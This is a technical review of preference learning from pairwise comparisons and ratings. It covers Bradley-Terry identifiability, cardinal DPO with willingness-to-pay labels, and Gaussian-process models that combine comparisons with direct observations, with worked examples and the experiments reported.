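The noise model is most likely to fail because some differences are easier to see than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the options are close from pairs that are hard because the important difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both kinds produce votes near 50–50, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a small gap for both.

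In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring i to j are

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

where R is the value a person would settle on after full consideration, β is the attention that the pair receives and η is any bias towards one option. Suppose there is no bias, and take any set of values that puts the options in the order the majorities imply. Setting βᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ / (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) for each pair makes those values fit the data perfectly. So if attention can vary freely between pairs, noisy comparisons reveal only order, just as error-free ones do. If biases can vary freely too, they do not reveal even that.

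Varying attention can also make the fitted order wrong. In a case Xing constructs, A is truly better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right for every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More data would not correct this, but counting majorities would give the right order.

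### Scores from people who share no scale

Ratings have the opposite weakness, since different people may use the same number to mean very different things. Many researchers have concluded that only the order within each rater's scores is worth keeping. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) disputes this, and is the only paper that Fageot and colleagues name as favouring ratings. Shah had earlier led the Mechanical Turk experiments in which comparisons did better.

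In their basic setting, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer turns the item's true value into a score through a strictly increasing function. The learner knows nothing else about this function, and an adversary may even choose it. Since neither reviewer has seen both items, neither can rank them, and a learner who uses only rankings must guess.

Choosing the item with the higher score seems an obvious improvement, but it can fail. If one reviewer reports true values between 0 and 1 and the other adds 1 to them, the second reviewer's item always wins, and the choice is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. Their solution is to choose at random, with a bias that grows with the gap between the scores. The learner names the higher-scored item with probability

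(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2,

where y₁ and y₂ are the scores and w is any increasing function that starts at or above 0 and stays below 1, such as w(d) = d / (1 + d).

Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the second reviewer is generous and adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.5, so the worse item leads by 0.7 and the learner is right 29% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.5, so the better item leads by 1.3 and the learner is right 78% of the time. Both assignments are equally likely, so the learner is right 54% of the time on average.

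The same thing happens with any pair of increasing functions. Call them g₁ and g₂, and let x₁ be the better item's true value and x₂ the worse item's. The better item leads by g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂) under one assignment and by g₂(x₁) − g₁(x₂) under the other. These leads add up to

[g₁(x₁) − g₁(x₂)] + [g₂(x₁) − g₂(x₂)],

and both brackets are positive because each reviewer would score the better item higher. If one lead is negative, the other must therefore be positive and larger, and trusting large gaps more than small ones pays off on average.

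The method's advantage over guessing is small. The simulations used true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and w(d) = d / (1 + d). When one reviewer added 1, the method made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was right about 54.5% of the time. When both reviewers reported true values, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher score would have made none. Wang and Shah extend the method to many reviewers by pairing them off and taking a majority vote. If each pair gave the right answer 54.5% of the time, a learner would need about 330 pairs, or 660 people, to be right 95% of the time.

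Under the same assumptions, a single reviewer who saw both items would order them without error. The result therefore supports keeping scores more than it supports asking for ratings instead of comparisons. In its strongest version, each reviewer scores two items from a longer list. If every true ranking is equally likely at the outset, a method that uses the scores recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only each reviewer's order, whatever the reviewers' scales. But the model assumes that scores always agree with the reviewer's own order. Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful work such as peer review, and they accept that on quick online tasks scores may contradict rankings and rankings are often easier to give.

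### An impossibility result for language models

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the order of people's preferences is not enough information for training language models. After a model's main training, developers commonly fine-tune it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Fine-tuning can improve some responses while making others worse. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples through one training run, 27% ended with a higher loss (the measure that training is meant to reduce) than they had at the start.

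Two models might differ on two prompts. Asked about a medicine, model A gives the correct dose and model B gives a dangerous one. Asked for a birthday message, model B writes the nicer one. A developer of a health service might value the correct dose at 100 and the nicer message at 1, and prefer model A. A developer of a greeting-card app, whose users hardly ever ask about medicine, might value the correct dose at 1 and the nicer message at 5, and prefer model B. Both developers give identical answers when they compare the responses one prompt at a time. Any algorithm that uses only those answers must make the same choice for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can pick the preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

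Here the algorithm lacks information about how large reward differences on one prompt are relative to those on another. Under standard axioms of rational choice, the value of a model is the sum over prompts of the expected reward r(x, y) of its response y to prompt x. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two such reward functions represent the same preferences exactly when one can be written as a·r(x, y) + b(x), where r is the other and a is positive. The offset b(x) can vary between prompts because every model has to answer every prompt. The multiplier a must be the same for all prompts, and choices between responses to a single prompt cannot ensure that.

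The theorem depends on two restrictions that are easy to miss, one of which is that each comparison stays within a single prompt. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles over whole courses of behaviour determine utility completely, except for its level and units. For example, a developer who prefers a 10% chance of fixing the dose to the certainty of a nicer message values the fix at more than ten times the nicer message. This choice is also a comparison, though people may find such questions difficult.

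The other restriction is that the answers are free of noise. Whitfill and Slocum respond that Bradley-Terry cannot recover how important a difference is from noisy choices, because people will reject an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost equally often. This is a strong objection, and it matches Xing's point that the share of votes partly measures how visible a difference is. Whitfill and Slocum also object that real datasets contain only one comparison per pair. This matters less, because a model that shares information between similar items, such as a Gaussian process, can work without repeated comparisons.

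### Prices for 25,000 improvements

To measure how much better one response is than another, Whitfill and Slocum asked people about their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments, each taking roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Money has equal steps, so a $5 improvement should be worth five $1 improvements, but we can't assume the same of points on a rating scale. The answers are still comparisons, with an amount attached. They support asking how much better one response is, but provide little evidence about rating responses one at a time.

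The prices were also hypothetical. On a small shared set of examples, the labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale, which works if the labellers saw equally important sets of prompts. Bradley-Terry requires only the noise around each gap to be logistic, and the gaps themselves can follow any distribution, so the prices' failure to follow a logistic distribution is not the evidence against the model that Whitfill and Slocum take it to be.

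They then compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the choices, and raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Their variant, cardinal DPO, adjusts the model until the gap it implies between two responses matches the stated price.

The most convincing experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%, and their results differed in only 48 cases. Prices therefore helped, but choices alone led to the preferred model most of the time, which might be surprising given the impossibility theorem. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the true advantage of using prices may be smaller.

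In the second experiment, an existing reward model stood in for human judgment. Cardinal DPO was trained on the exact gaps between the model's scores, and ordinary DPO only on the signs of those gaps. A reward model of the same type graded the results. Cardinal DPO achieved 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. This shows how valuable the gaps are when they are measured without error, but human prices do contain error.

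The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human prices. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the response that people preferred, first counting all cases equally and then weighting them by price or by importance, as judged by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each cell gives the result for ordinary DPO, then for cardinal DPO. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

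| Measure | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases equal | 50.0% / 65.0% | 51.1% / 51.6% | 34.0% / 34.0% |
| Weighted by price | 47.2% / 75.6% | 52.8% / 56.7% | 22.8% / 28.2% |
| Weighted by importance | 47.7% / 65.6% | 46.0% / 49.0% | 24.8% / 26.9% |

Cardinal DPO is never worse in this table, and it does better on every weighted measure, as expected if it concentrates on what matters. The size of the advantage is much less certain. With price weighting it ranges from 4 to 28 percentage points, and at β = 0.25 both methods do worse than chance. Whitfill and Slocum used β = 0.1 for their main results. At that setting, cardinal DPO did better where responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a test scored by wins against GPT-4, its win rate was 5.9% against 3.8%, which is 55% more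 wins but a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. These figures have no error bars, and general knowledge tests showed almost no difference.

### When the order is enough

Supporters of comparisons can reply that many learners never need a level or a distance. A doctor who must give either treatment A or treatment B only needs to know which is better, and so does a viewer choosing a film from a fixed list. But the choice requires a level if the doctor may give neither treatment, or a distance if B costs more and somebody has to decide whether its extra safety is worth the price.

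A learner who wants only the order of the options still needs a method that infers it correctly from the answers. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) studies comparisons pooled from people whose tastes differ. The usual fit gives some preferences too little weight, but the paper's estimator recovers the order of average utility if tastes vary symmetrically around the average.

Because the results depended on chance, ranking the three outcomes did not show whether the safe or the risky action was better, but a person could also compare the actions themselves. Knox and colleagues model such comparisons by assuming that people prefer the better decision even when it turned out badly. They prove that these answers are enough to find the best course of action, even without noise. In a delivery game they built, this model also predicted people's real preferences better than one based on the rewards collected.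 However, it assumes that people can recognise a good decision.

When an agent acts over many steps, the effect of the undetermined constant depends on whether it is added to the total reward of a sequence or to the reward at each step. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that comparisons of whole sequences, with logistic noise, determine each sequence's total reward up to one constant, which cannot change which course of action is best. Knox and colleagues consider comparisons of short clips of equal length, where the constant is added to every step. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best plan is to reach the exit quickly. Changing the reward to +1 per step alters no comparison between clips of equal length, but an agent that maximised it would stay in the maze as long as it could.

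## The argument for combining both in one Gaussian process

A few direct answers can supply the level that comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose a doctor has compared treatments A and B so often that the gap between their log-odds of harm is certain. With independent priors of variance 1, each log-odds still has a standard deviation of 0.71. One direct reading of B with an error variance of 1 cuts that to 0.58, and ten readings cut it to 0.29. The standard deviation for A falls equally, even without a direct reading of A, because the gap between the two is known.

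This effect follows from Bayes' theorem as long as both kinds of answer depend on the same latent function. The main difficulties are computing the posterior and handling cases where the two sources measure slightly different things.

### One posterior for all the answers

The joint model multiplies the Gaussian-process prior by one factor for each answer:

posterior(f) ∝ prior(f) × ∏ᵢ N(yᵢ; f(xᵢ), τ²) × ∏ₖ Φ((f(aₖ) − f(bₖ)) / s).

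The first product covers the direct observations. Each factor is the normal density of yᵢ, the answer about option xᵢ, and τ is the standard deviation of the answer's error. The second product covers the comparisons, where aₖ is the option the source ranked higher and bₖ is the other one. The error in a judged difference has standard deviation s, which Chu and Ghahramani write as √2σ.

Other kinds of answer fit in the same way. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) handles star ratings by cutting the latent scale at points b₁, b₂, …. The probability of j stars is Φ((bⱼ − f(x))/τ) − Φ((bⱼ₋₁ − f(x))/τ), and the learner estimates the cut-points along with the noise. A thumbs-up is the special case with a single cut.

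The two noise levels need to be separate because people may be better at one task than the other. In the Mechanical Turk experiments, comparisons were probably less noisy than ratings for the areas of circles, but noisier for ages. With comparisons alone, we can set the comparison noise s to 1, since that only fixes the units. When direct observations already fix the units, s has to be estimated, and it determines how far a comparison should move the posterior.

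### One update by hand

Let the log-odds of harm under A and B have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. A study of B gives a direct reading of −0.5 (a 38% risk) with error variance 1. The prior and the reading are equally precise, so the posterior mean for B is −0.25, halfway between 0 and −0.5, and the variance for B halves to 0.5.

The difference d = f(A) − f(B) now has mean m = 0.25 and variance v = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A is probably the riskier treatment, but the probability that B is riskier is Φ(−0.25/√1.5), or about 0.42.

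Next, a source whose comparisons have an error variance of s² = 1 reports that A is riskier. Moment matching replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. With φ for the normal density, the formulas are

z = m / √(v + s²), r = φ(z) / Φ(z),

new mean = m + v·r / √(v + s²),

new variance = v − v²·r(r + z) / (v + s²).

Here z is 0.158 and r is 0.700. The mean of the difference rises by 0.66, to 0.91, its variance falls to 0.96, and the chance of a wrong sign drops to 0.18.

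| | Prior | After the reading of B | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for A | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Mean for B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.47 |
| Variance for A | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Variance for B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Mean of the difference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Variance of the difference | 2 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| Chance that B is really the riskier | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The comparison moves A by 0.44 and B by 0.22. Each value moves in proportion to its variance before the comparison, which was 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If the doctor had known B's risk exactly, only A would have moved. Comparing an unfamiliar treatment with a well-studied one therefore works much like a rough direct measurement of the unfamiliar one.

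The comparison also leaves A and B with a correlation of 0.21. If a second reading of B were one unit above its current mean, the estimate for B would rise by 0.31 and the estimate for A by 0.08. Before the comparison, a reading of B had no effect on the estimate for A.

A less reliable source would have changed all the estimates less. With s² = 4 instead of 1, the chance of a wrong sign would have fallen only to about 0.26. After the update, the model gives an 82% chance that A is riskier, but only a 74% chance that the same source would choose A if asked again, because the source can make a new mistake. Chu and Ghahramani's prediction formula gives this lower figure by adding the noise in a comparison to the uncertainty about the latent values.

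### When the factors should not be multiplied

Multiplying the factors assumes that the answers are conditionally independent given f, so once f is known, the error in one answer does not help predict the error in another. This is plausible when different people answer, or when one person judges afresh each time, but it fails when answers share an error.

An error can belong to an option and so affect every comparison that includes it. Suppose three films have equal latent values, and a viewer sees each one once and forms an impression with some random error. If the viewer then compares the films from memory, film X beats both Y and Z with probability 1/3, because each film is equally likely to have made the best impression. Treating the two comparisons as independent gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is too low because an error in X's favor helps it in both.

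Benavoli and Azzimonti show how serious this problem can be with a simulation about choosing a home temperature. They drew one noisy value for each whole degree from 10 to 25 °C, then used those fixed values to answer 80 different comparisons. The model that multiplied the usual factors fitted the noise, got the shape of the curve wrong and clearly understated its uncertainty. They correct this by giving each temperature its own unknown error with a normal prior, and treating each comparison as an error-free judgment between the values plus their errors. The two models are equivalent if no option appears in more than one comparison.

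A learner can also create a shared error by accident. Suppose it receives direct readings of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, each with an error variance of 1. The chance that A is actually below B is then 31%. If the learner notices that A's reading was higher and adds this as a comparison with s² = 1, that chance falls to 14%, although the learner has no new information. A comparison belongs in the product only if somebody made it as a separate judgment.

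A rater's offset is also a shared error, which is why the model needs to include it as another unknown.

### Computing a posterior that is not Gaussian

With direct readings alone, the posterior is Gaussian because a product of normal curves is another normal curve. A comparison instead contributes a factor that is close to 0 when the difference strongly contradicts the answer and levels off at 1 when the difference strongly agrees. Multiplying by this factor removes one side of the distribution and leaves the other almost unchanged. In the worked example, the exact posterior density of d is proportional to N(d; 0.25, 1.5) × Φ(d), which is skewed.

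The table compares the exact result with three Gaussian approximations. The last column repeats the example with a comparison that is always correct, so the true chance of a wrong sign is zero.

| Method | Mean of d | Variance of d | Chance of a wrong sign | Same, error-free comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.914 | 0.959 | 17.5% | 0% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.914 | 0.959 | 17.5% | 8.6% |
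| Variational | 0.913 | 0.940 | 17.3% | undefined |
| Laplace | 0.801 | 0.913 | 20.1% | 41.9% |

Any of these methods would do for a single noisy comparison. If the comparison is error-free, however, the answer has no effect on the Laplace approximation, and even expectation propagation gives a sizeable probability to values that the answer rules out. The choice of method therefore matters most when comparisons are very reliable, and these are also the most useful comparisons.

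Laplace is the oldest of these methods in preference learning with Gaussian processes, and the simplest. Chu and Ghahramani look for the latent values that minimise

−Σₖ ln Φ((f(aₖ) − f(bₖ)) / s) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where K is the matrix of prior covariances between the options. They prove that this function is convex, so a search downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Direct readings add squared-error terms, which are also convex, so the argument carries over to mixed data. The method then fits a Gaussian around the minimum, using the curvature there. Its cost grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, however many comparisons link them. Its error comes from using the peak of a lopsided distribution as the mean. In the error-free case, the peak was already on the permitted side, where the factor is flat, so nothing moved.

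Expectation propagation (EP) applies moment matching repeatedly. The result of a single pass through the answers depends on their order. If the comparison in the worked example had arrived before the reading of B, moment matching would have put the final difference at 0.93 instead of 0.91. EP avoids this by storing a Gaussian stand-in for each comparison. It removes one stand-in at a time, multiplies the true factor back in, and matches the mean and variance again, repeating this until the stand-ins stop changing. Benavoli and colleagues cite a 2008 study of yes-or-no data by Nickisch and Rasmussen, who found EP the most accurate of the Gaussian approximations and only slightly slower than the fastest Laplace method. EP can also handle a lot of data. *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning* describes an algorithm built on EP or similar approximations and tests it on up to about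 3 million observations.

The variational method searches for the Gaussian distribution q that maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. For several kinds of answer at once, *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* gives the bound as

Σₜ E_q[log pₜ(yₜ | fₜ)] − KL(q(u), p(u)).

Here t indexes the kinds of answer, and u holds the values of f at a modest number of chosen inputs, which summarise the whole function. The last term penalises differences between q and the prior. A new kind of answer only adds one term to the sum, so the method is convenient for mixed data. If the number of chosen inputs is fixed, the amount of computation also grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, rather than to its cube.

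Variational posteriors tend to be too narrow, as the variance of 0.940 in the table illustrates. They may also work badly when one source is far more precise than another. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* combines yes-or-no answers with numerical values that experts know in advance, such as the fact that a viewer comparing two identical images can only guess. In preliminary experiments, a model that gave those values an error variance of 0.0001 used most of its capacity to fit them and was slow to adapt to new answers. The recommended remedy is to give the values a larger error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 plus a fifth of the value.

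The posterior can also be exact. Benavoli and colleagues prove that combining a Gaussian-process prior with normal readings and probit comparisons always gives a skew Gaussian process, a family that includes ordinary Gaussian processes. Adding more answers of either kind keeps the posterior in this family.

The worked example shows how to sample from it. Let e be the difference as the source perceives it, which is d plus the source's error. Before the comparison, e has mean 0.25 and variance 2.5. The answer "A is riskier" means that e is positive. So the learner draws e from that normal distribution with the negative part cut off, then sets

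d = 0.25 + 0.6(e − 0.25) + a normal error with variance 0.6.

The values of d produced this way follow the exact posterior, with a mean of 0.914. With many comparisons, the learner has to draw all the perceived differences together so that each one matches its answer. The lin-ess sampler does this without wasting draws. It starts from a point that satisfies every answer, draws a second point from the unrestricted distribution and passes an ellipse through the two. It then calculates which parts of the ellipse satisfy all the answers and picks a random point on them. Once the learner has draws for the options already asked about, it can reuse them to predict any new option.

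Benavoli and colleagues report that computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, as it does in ordinary Gaussian-process regression. The word "exact" needs a qualification, because the formula contains the probability that a large set of correlated normal variables all fall on the right side of their limits, and nobody has a simple expression for that. Sampling the latent function avoids computing this probability, but estimating the length-scale and noise requires it, so Benavoli and Azzimonti use a Laplace approximation for that step. They cite Takeno and colleagues (2023), who found sampling more accurate than Laplace, EP and variational approximations for comparison data.

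General-purpose Markov chain Monte Carlo is slower but can sample the length-scale and noise together with the latent values, so the predictions account for uncertainty about them. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* uses a version called the No-U-Turn Sampler. The sampler's estimates contain random error that shrinks with more draws, and the learner usually has to run it again after each batch of answers, which can take too long if a person is waiting for the next question.

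### A kernel for pairs

Another approach models the difference between two options directly. Let g(a, b) = f(a) − f(b). If f is a Gaussian process with kernel k, then g is also a Gaussian process, and expanding the covariance of two differences gives its kernel:

k_pref((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c).

*Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues) calls this the preference kernel. It turns a comparison into a yes-or-no answer about one input, the pair, so any software for yes-or-no data can learn from comparisons unmodified.

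If one treatment's risk at different ages is modelled with a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 10 years, k_pref gives the difference in risk between a 50-year-old and a 60-year-old a correlation of 0.99 with the difference between a 51-year-old and a 61-year-old. The two comparisons have no patient in common, but the answer to one is almost an answer to the other. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's temperature example, the model was nearly certain after 40 comparisons that the person preferred 20 °C to 18 °C, although none of the 40 compared those two temperatures directly. After 19 comparisons, the preference was still uncertain.

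The kernel also makes the latent preferences consistent. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of g exactly, and g(a, c) always equals g(a, b) + g(b, c), so the latent preferences cannot run in a circle, although real people's preferences sometimes do. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a different kernel that keeps the sign reversal but drops the additivity. With that kernel, a learner can no longer assume that each option has a single value f, so there is no latent value for direct observations to measure.

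The preference kernel alone cannot model direct observations, because g contains only differences between values of f. We can solve this by keeping f in the model and including the covariance between single values and differences. For the value at x and the pair (a, b), this covariance is k(x, a) − k(x, b). Direct observations and comparisons can then share one covariance matrix.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The pair version's covariance matrix has one row for each compared pair, whereas Chu and Ghahramani's has one row for each option. If a learner compares every pair among 100 films, the matrix has 4,950 rows instead of 100, and the computation, which grows with the cube of the number of rows, is about 120,000 times greater. Nielsen (2015), in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, works out when each version needs less computation. The pair version can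 be faster only when most options appear in just one comparison. Even then, there are at most twice as many options as pairs, so the cubic term is at most eight times smaller.

### Graded comparisons

A plain comparison discards the size of the difference, which Whitfill and Slocum tried to recover with willingness-to-pay questions. If people can report the difference itself, with normal errors, the mathematics is easier because the posterior is exactly Gaussian, as Nielsen shows. In the worked example, a reported difference with an error variance of 1 would reduce the variance of d from 1.5 to 0.6, whatever its value, while the plain comparison reduced it to 0.96.

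Few people can state a difference in log-odds, but many can move a slider. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen (2011), in *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes*, built a likelihood for answers between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.5 means that the person has no preference, and answers nearer 0 or 1 mean a stronger preference for the first or second option. They model the answer with a beta distribution, which is confined to that range, and set its mean to the probit probability

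μ = Φ((f(second) − f(first)) / √2σ).

Another parameter, ν, describes how consistently the person uses the slider. The variance of an answer is μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), so for μ = 0.7 the standard deviation is 0.23 at ν = 3 and 0.08 at ν = 30.

This variance lets us compare a graded answer with plain comparisons. If a learner estimated μ as the fraction of n plain comparisons in which people chose the second option, the estimate would have variance μ(1 − μ)/n, so one slider answer at ν = 10 is as precise as 11 plain comparisons. This assumes that people place the slider, on average, exactly at the probability with which they would choose the second option, which nothing guarantees. Some people avoid the ends of a slider and others use almost only the ends, so graded comparisons bring back part of the scale-use problem that plain comparisons avoid. The direction of the answer is still reliable as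 long as everybody understands the midpoint in the same way.

Jensen and colleagues tested the method on a known curve with three peaks, sampled at 101 points. They simulated slider answers about random pairs at three noise levels and produced plain comparisons by recording only which side of 0.5 each answer fell on. Over 100 repetitions, the graded model learned to predict preferences from fewer questions than the plain model did. With the correct ν, it learned about as fast from heavily or moderately noisy answers as the plain model did from noise-free ones, and having to estimate ν slowed it only slightly. Underestimating the noise did far more harm than overestimating it, so they chose a prior for ν that gives more weight to noisy users. However, the simulated answers came from the same beta distribution that the model used, so the test shows how much graded answers help if the model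 is right, but not whether real people use sliders this way.

A coarser kind of graded answer lets people say that they see no difference. Benavoli and Azzimonti model it with a threshold δ, so that a person states a preference only if the latent gap exceeds δ and answers "no difference" if the gap lies between −δ and δ. This answer is useful because a forced choice between two nearly equal options looks like any other choice.

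### Sources that measure different functions

The joint model so far assumes that every answer reflects the same function f, but often the sources reflect different, related functions. For example, a simulator can score how smoothly an automated car drives, while a passenger compares two rides by comfort. Treating the simulator's score as a direct measurement of comfort would pull the model's estimate towards the wrong function, and more simulations would reduce its uncertainty without correcting the error.

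*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* adapts two standard models to this problem. The first, coregionalisation, gives each source its own function and lets the functions correlate. The covariance between source h at x and source h′ at x′ is

B(h, h′) · k(x, x′),

where the small matrix B holds the variance of each function and the correlation ρ between them. Suppose measured and felt discomfort both have prior variance 1 and ρ is 0.8. A measurement with an error variance of 1 halves the variance of measured discomfort, to 0.5, but reduces that of felt discomfort only to 0.68. Even a perfect measurement of the same ride would leave it at 0.36. The correlation therefore limits how much direct observations can teach about the function that people are judging.

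The learner has to estimate ρ from the data, which is hard with few comparisons. The paper restricts ρ to values from 0 to 1 and uses a prior that favours values near 1, so that the simulator's scores influence the model before the passenger has answered anything.

The second, autoregressive, model is hierarchical. It treats the passenger's function as the simulator's function plus a correction:

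f_passenger(x) = f_simulator(x) + δ(x),

where δ is a separate Gaussian process. The learner first fits f_simulator to the numerical scores, then uses the comparisons to learn δ. Wherever the comparisons give no reason to depart from the simulator, the correction stays near zero. The usual version multiplies f_simulator by an unknown constant as well, but comparisons alone do not fix the scale of the passenger's function, so the learner can drop the constant and let the scale of δ adjust instead. That works if the constant is positive. A simulator that ranked rides in roughly the opposite order to the passenger would need a large correction everywhere.

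When the learner evaluates a comparison, it also has to allow for uncertainty about the simulator's function. The paper adds this to the noise, so the probability that the passenger prefers a to b is Φ of the expected difference divided by

√(Var[f_simulator(a) − f_simulator(b)] + 2σ²).

Treating this uncertainty as independent noise in each comparison brings back the shared-error problem, because an error in the estimate of f_simulator(a) affects every comparison that involves a. The problem should be small if the simulator has already produced many scores, as in the paper's example, where 100 simulated runs came before the first comparison. It could be serious if the simulator has produced only a few scores.

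In that example, which tuned a car's trajectory planner for a simulated passenger, the autoregressive model gave steadier results than coregionalisation. The paper's explanation is that the autoregressive model assumes one rough source and one better one, which matched the problem, while coregionalisation treated the sources as equals and had to learn their relationship from limited data. This explanation is a conjecture based on one application with five trials. Coregionalisation may suit problems where neither source is clearly a rough version of the other.

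When the data come from many people, each person may have a different function. Houlsby and colleagues write each user's function as a weighted sum of a few functions that all users share, so the model can learn about one user from others with similar tastes. Multiplying unknown weights by unknown functions creates a factor that EP handles badly, so they use a variational update for that factor and EP for the rest.

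None of these models lets a direct measurement of one function fix the level of another. In the autoregressive model, comparisons cannot determine a constant offset in δ, so only a direct answer from the passenger could show that every ride is less comfortable, by the same amount, than the simulator predicts.

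## Experiments that mix comparisons with direct observations

A learner that gets ratings on top of comparisons usually predicts better than one that gets only the comparisons, but it also has more data. To find out whether the mixture itself helps, an experimenter has to give both learners the same total time, money or number of questions. So far, experimenters have done this mostly in simulations, while studies with real people have tended to compare learners with unequal amounts of data.

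For the same effort, a mixture of ratings and comparisons should often do no better than the more informative kind alone, because precision, the inverse of variance, adds up over independent answers. Suppose a minute of rating adds 2 units of precision to the estimated gap between two films, and a minute of comparing adds 3. An hour of rating then adds 120 units, an hour of comparing adds 180, and half an hour of each adds 150. The mixture can do better than comparing alone only if one kind of answer makes the other more informative, for example by showing which pairs are useful to compare, or if each kind provides information the other misses.

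### Confidence ratings on top of comparisons

Two experiments in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* added ratings to choices people were already making. In the first, five people each touched 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, chose the rougher one and rated their confidence from one to nine. In the second, one of the paper's authors watched pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, chose the more natural gait 472 times and rated each choice from one to three.

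Because confidence reflects the size of the gap between two options, the model divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each level of confidence. A rating becomes less likely the further the gap lies from its interval. With three levels and cuts at 0.5 and 1, a gap of 0.7 gives low, medium and high ratings with probabilities of 32%, 39% and 29%. For a gap of 3, the probabilities are 7%, 11% and 82%. A single rating therefore gives the learner little information about a moderate gap but helps it recognise a large one.

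For the surfaces, the model learned from 20 of each person's pairs and predicted the other 30, over 100 random splits. Confidence ratings improved the predictions for four of the five people. The fifth person rated their confidence seven or higher 84% of the time, and the model merged seven, eight and nine into one level, so it treated most of that person's ratings as identical. For the robot, ratings consistently improved the predictions. A version with two latent functions instead of one shared function also predicted better than a model trained on choices alone, but it overfitted and did worse than the shared version.

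Both learners had the same number of comparisons, but the experiments did not count the effort of the extra ratings. The paper acknowledges that the ratings burden participants and may slow them down, and suggests asking for them only early on. If confidence ratings add as little time as Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay questions did, 20 comparisons with ratings would take as long as 21 or 22 without, and one or two more comparisons seem unlikely to close the gap between the learners. Both experiments tested graded comparisons, so they provide no evidence on whether rating each surface separately would have helped.

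### Values that nobody has to ask for

The same paper's third experiment added direct observations that didn't require anyone to answer a question. A headset that films the room and shows it to the wearer distorts depth if its cameras sit away from the wearer's eyes. The aim was to find which combinations of two camera offsets and a time delay people can detect less than 75% of the time. On each trial, a person sees a correct image and a distorted one and has to pick the distorted one. With no distortion, people can only guess, so the probability of a right answer is 50%. With the largest distortions, it is close to 100%.

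The model took 21 such values as numerical observations, one at zero distortion and 20 at the edges of the range. The baseline encoded similar knowledge as invented answers: five right and five wrong at zero distortion, and one right at each edge point. The model with numerical values identified the undetectable region more accurately than the baseline, especially in the early rounds. In a further comparison, models with neither numerical values nor invented answers learned slowest.

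Both learners asked the same number of questions, so effort was equal, but the answers came from a simulation, a smooth curve fitted to 900 real responses. The values at the edges came from the same curve, which was also used to score the learners. A real expert would know only that detection there is nearly certain. The model allowed for errors in these values, so the advantage from using them was probably modest.

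### Simulated drives before a passenger's choices

Numerical data can also come from a simulator, as in the car example from *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*. The example tunes five settings that control how strongly the car avoids hard acceleration, braking, cornering and jerky movements. The simulated passenger always preferred the drive that better matched a model of one particular driver. The two mixed learners started with 100 drives scored by their resemblance to a range of human drivers, while the baseline learner had only the passenger's comparisons.

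Over five trials, the baseline needed about 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, to find settings as good as those the mixed learners had before their first comparison. The mixed learners also showed the passenger fewer bad drives, which would matter to a real passenger. Total effort was not equal, because the mixed learners also used the 100 simulated drives and the baseline got nothing in their place. Using simulated drives to reach that level of performance reduces total effort if a drive with a passenger takes more than about three to five times as much effort as a simulated one, which is almost certainly true in practice.

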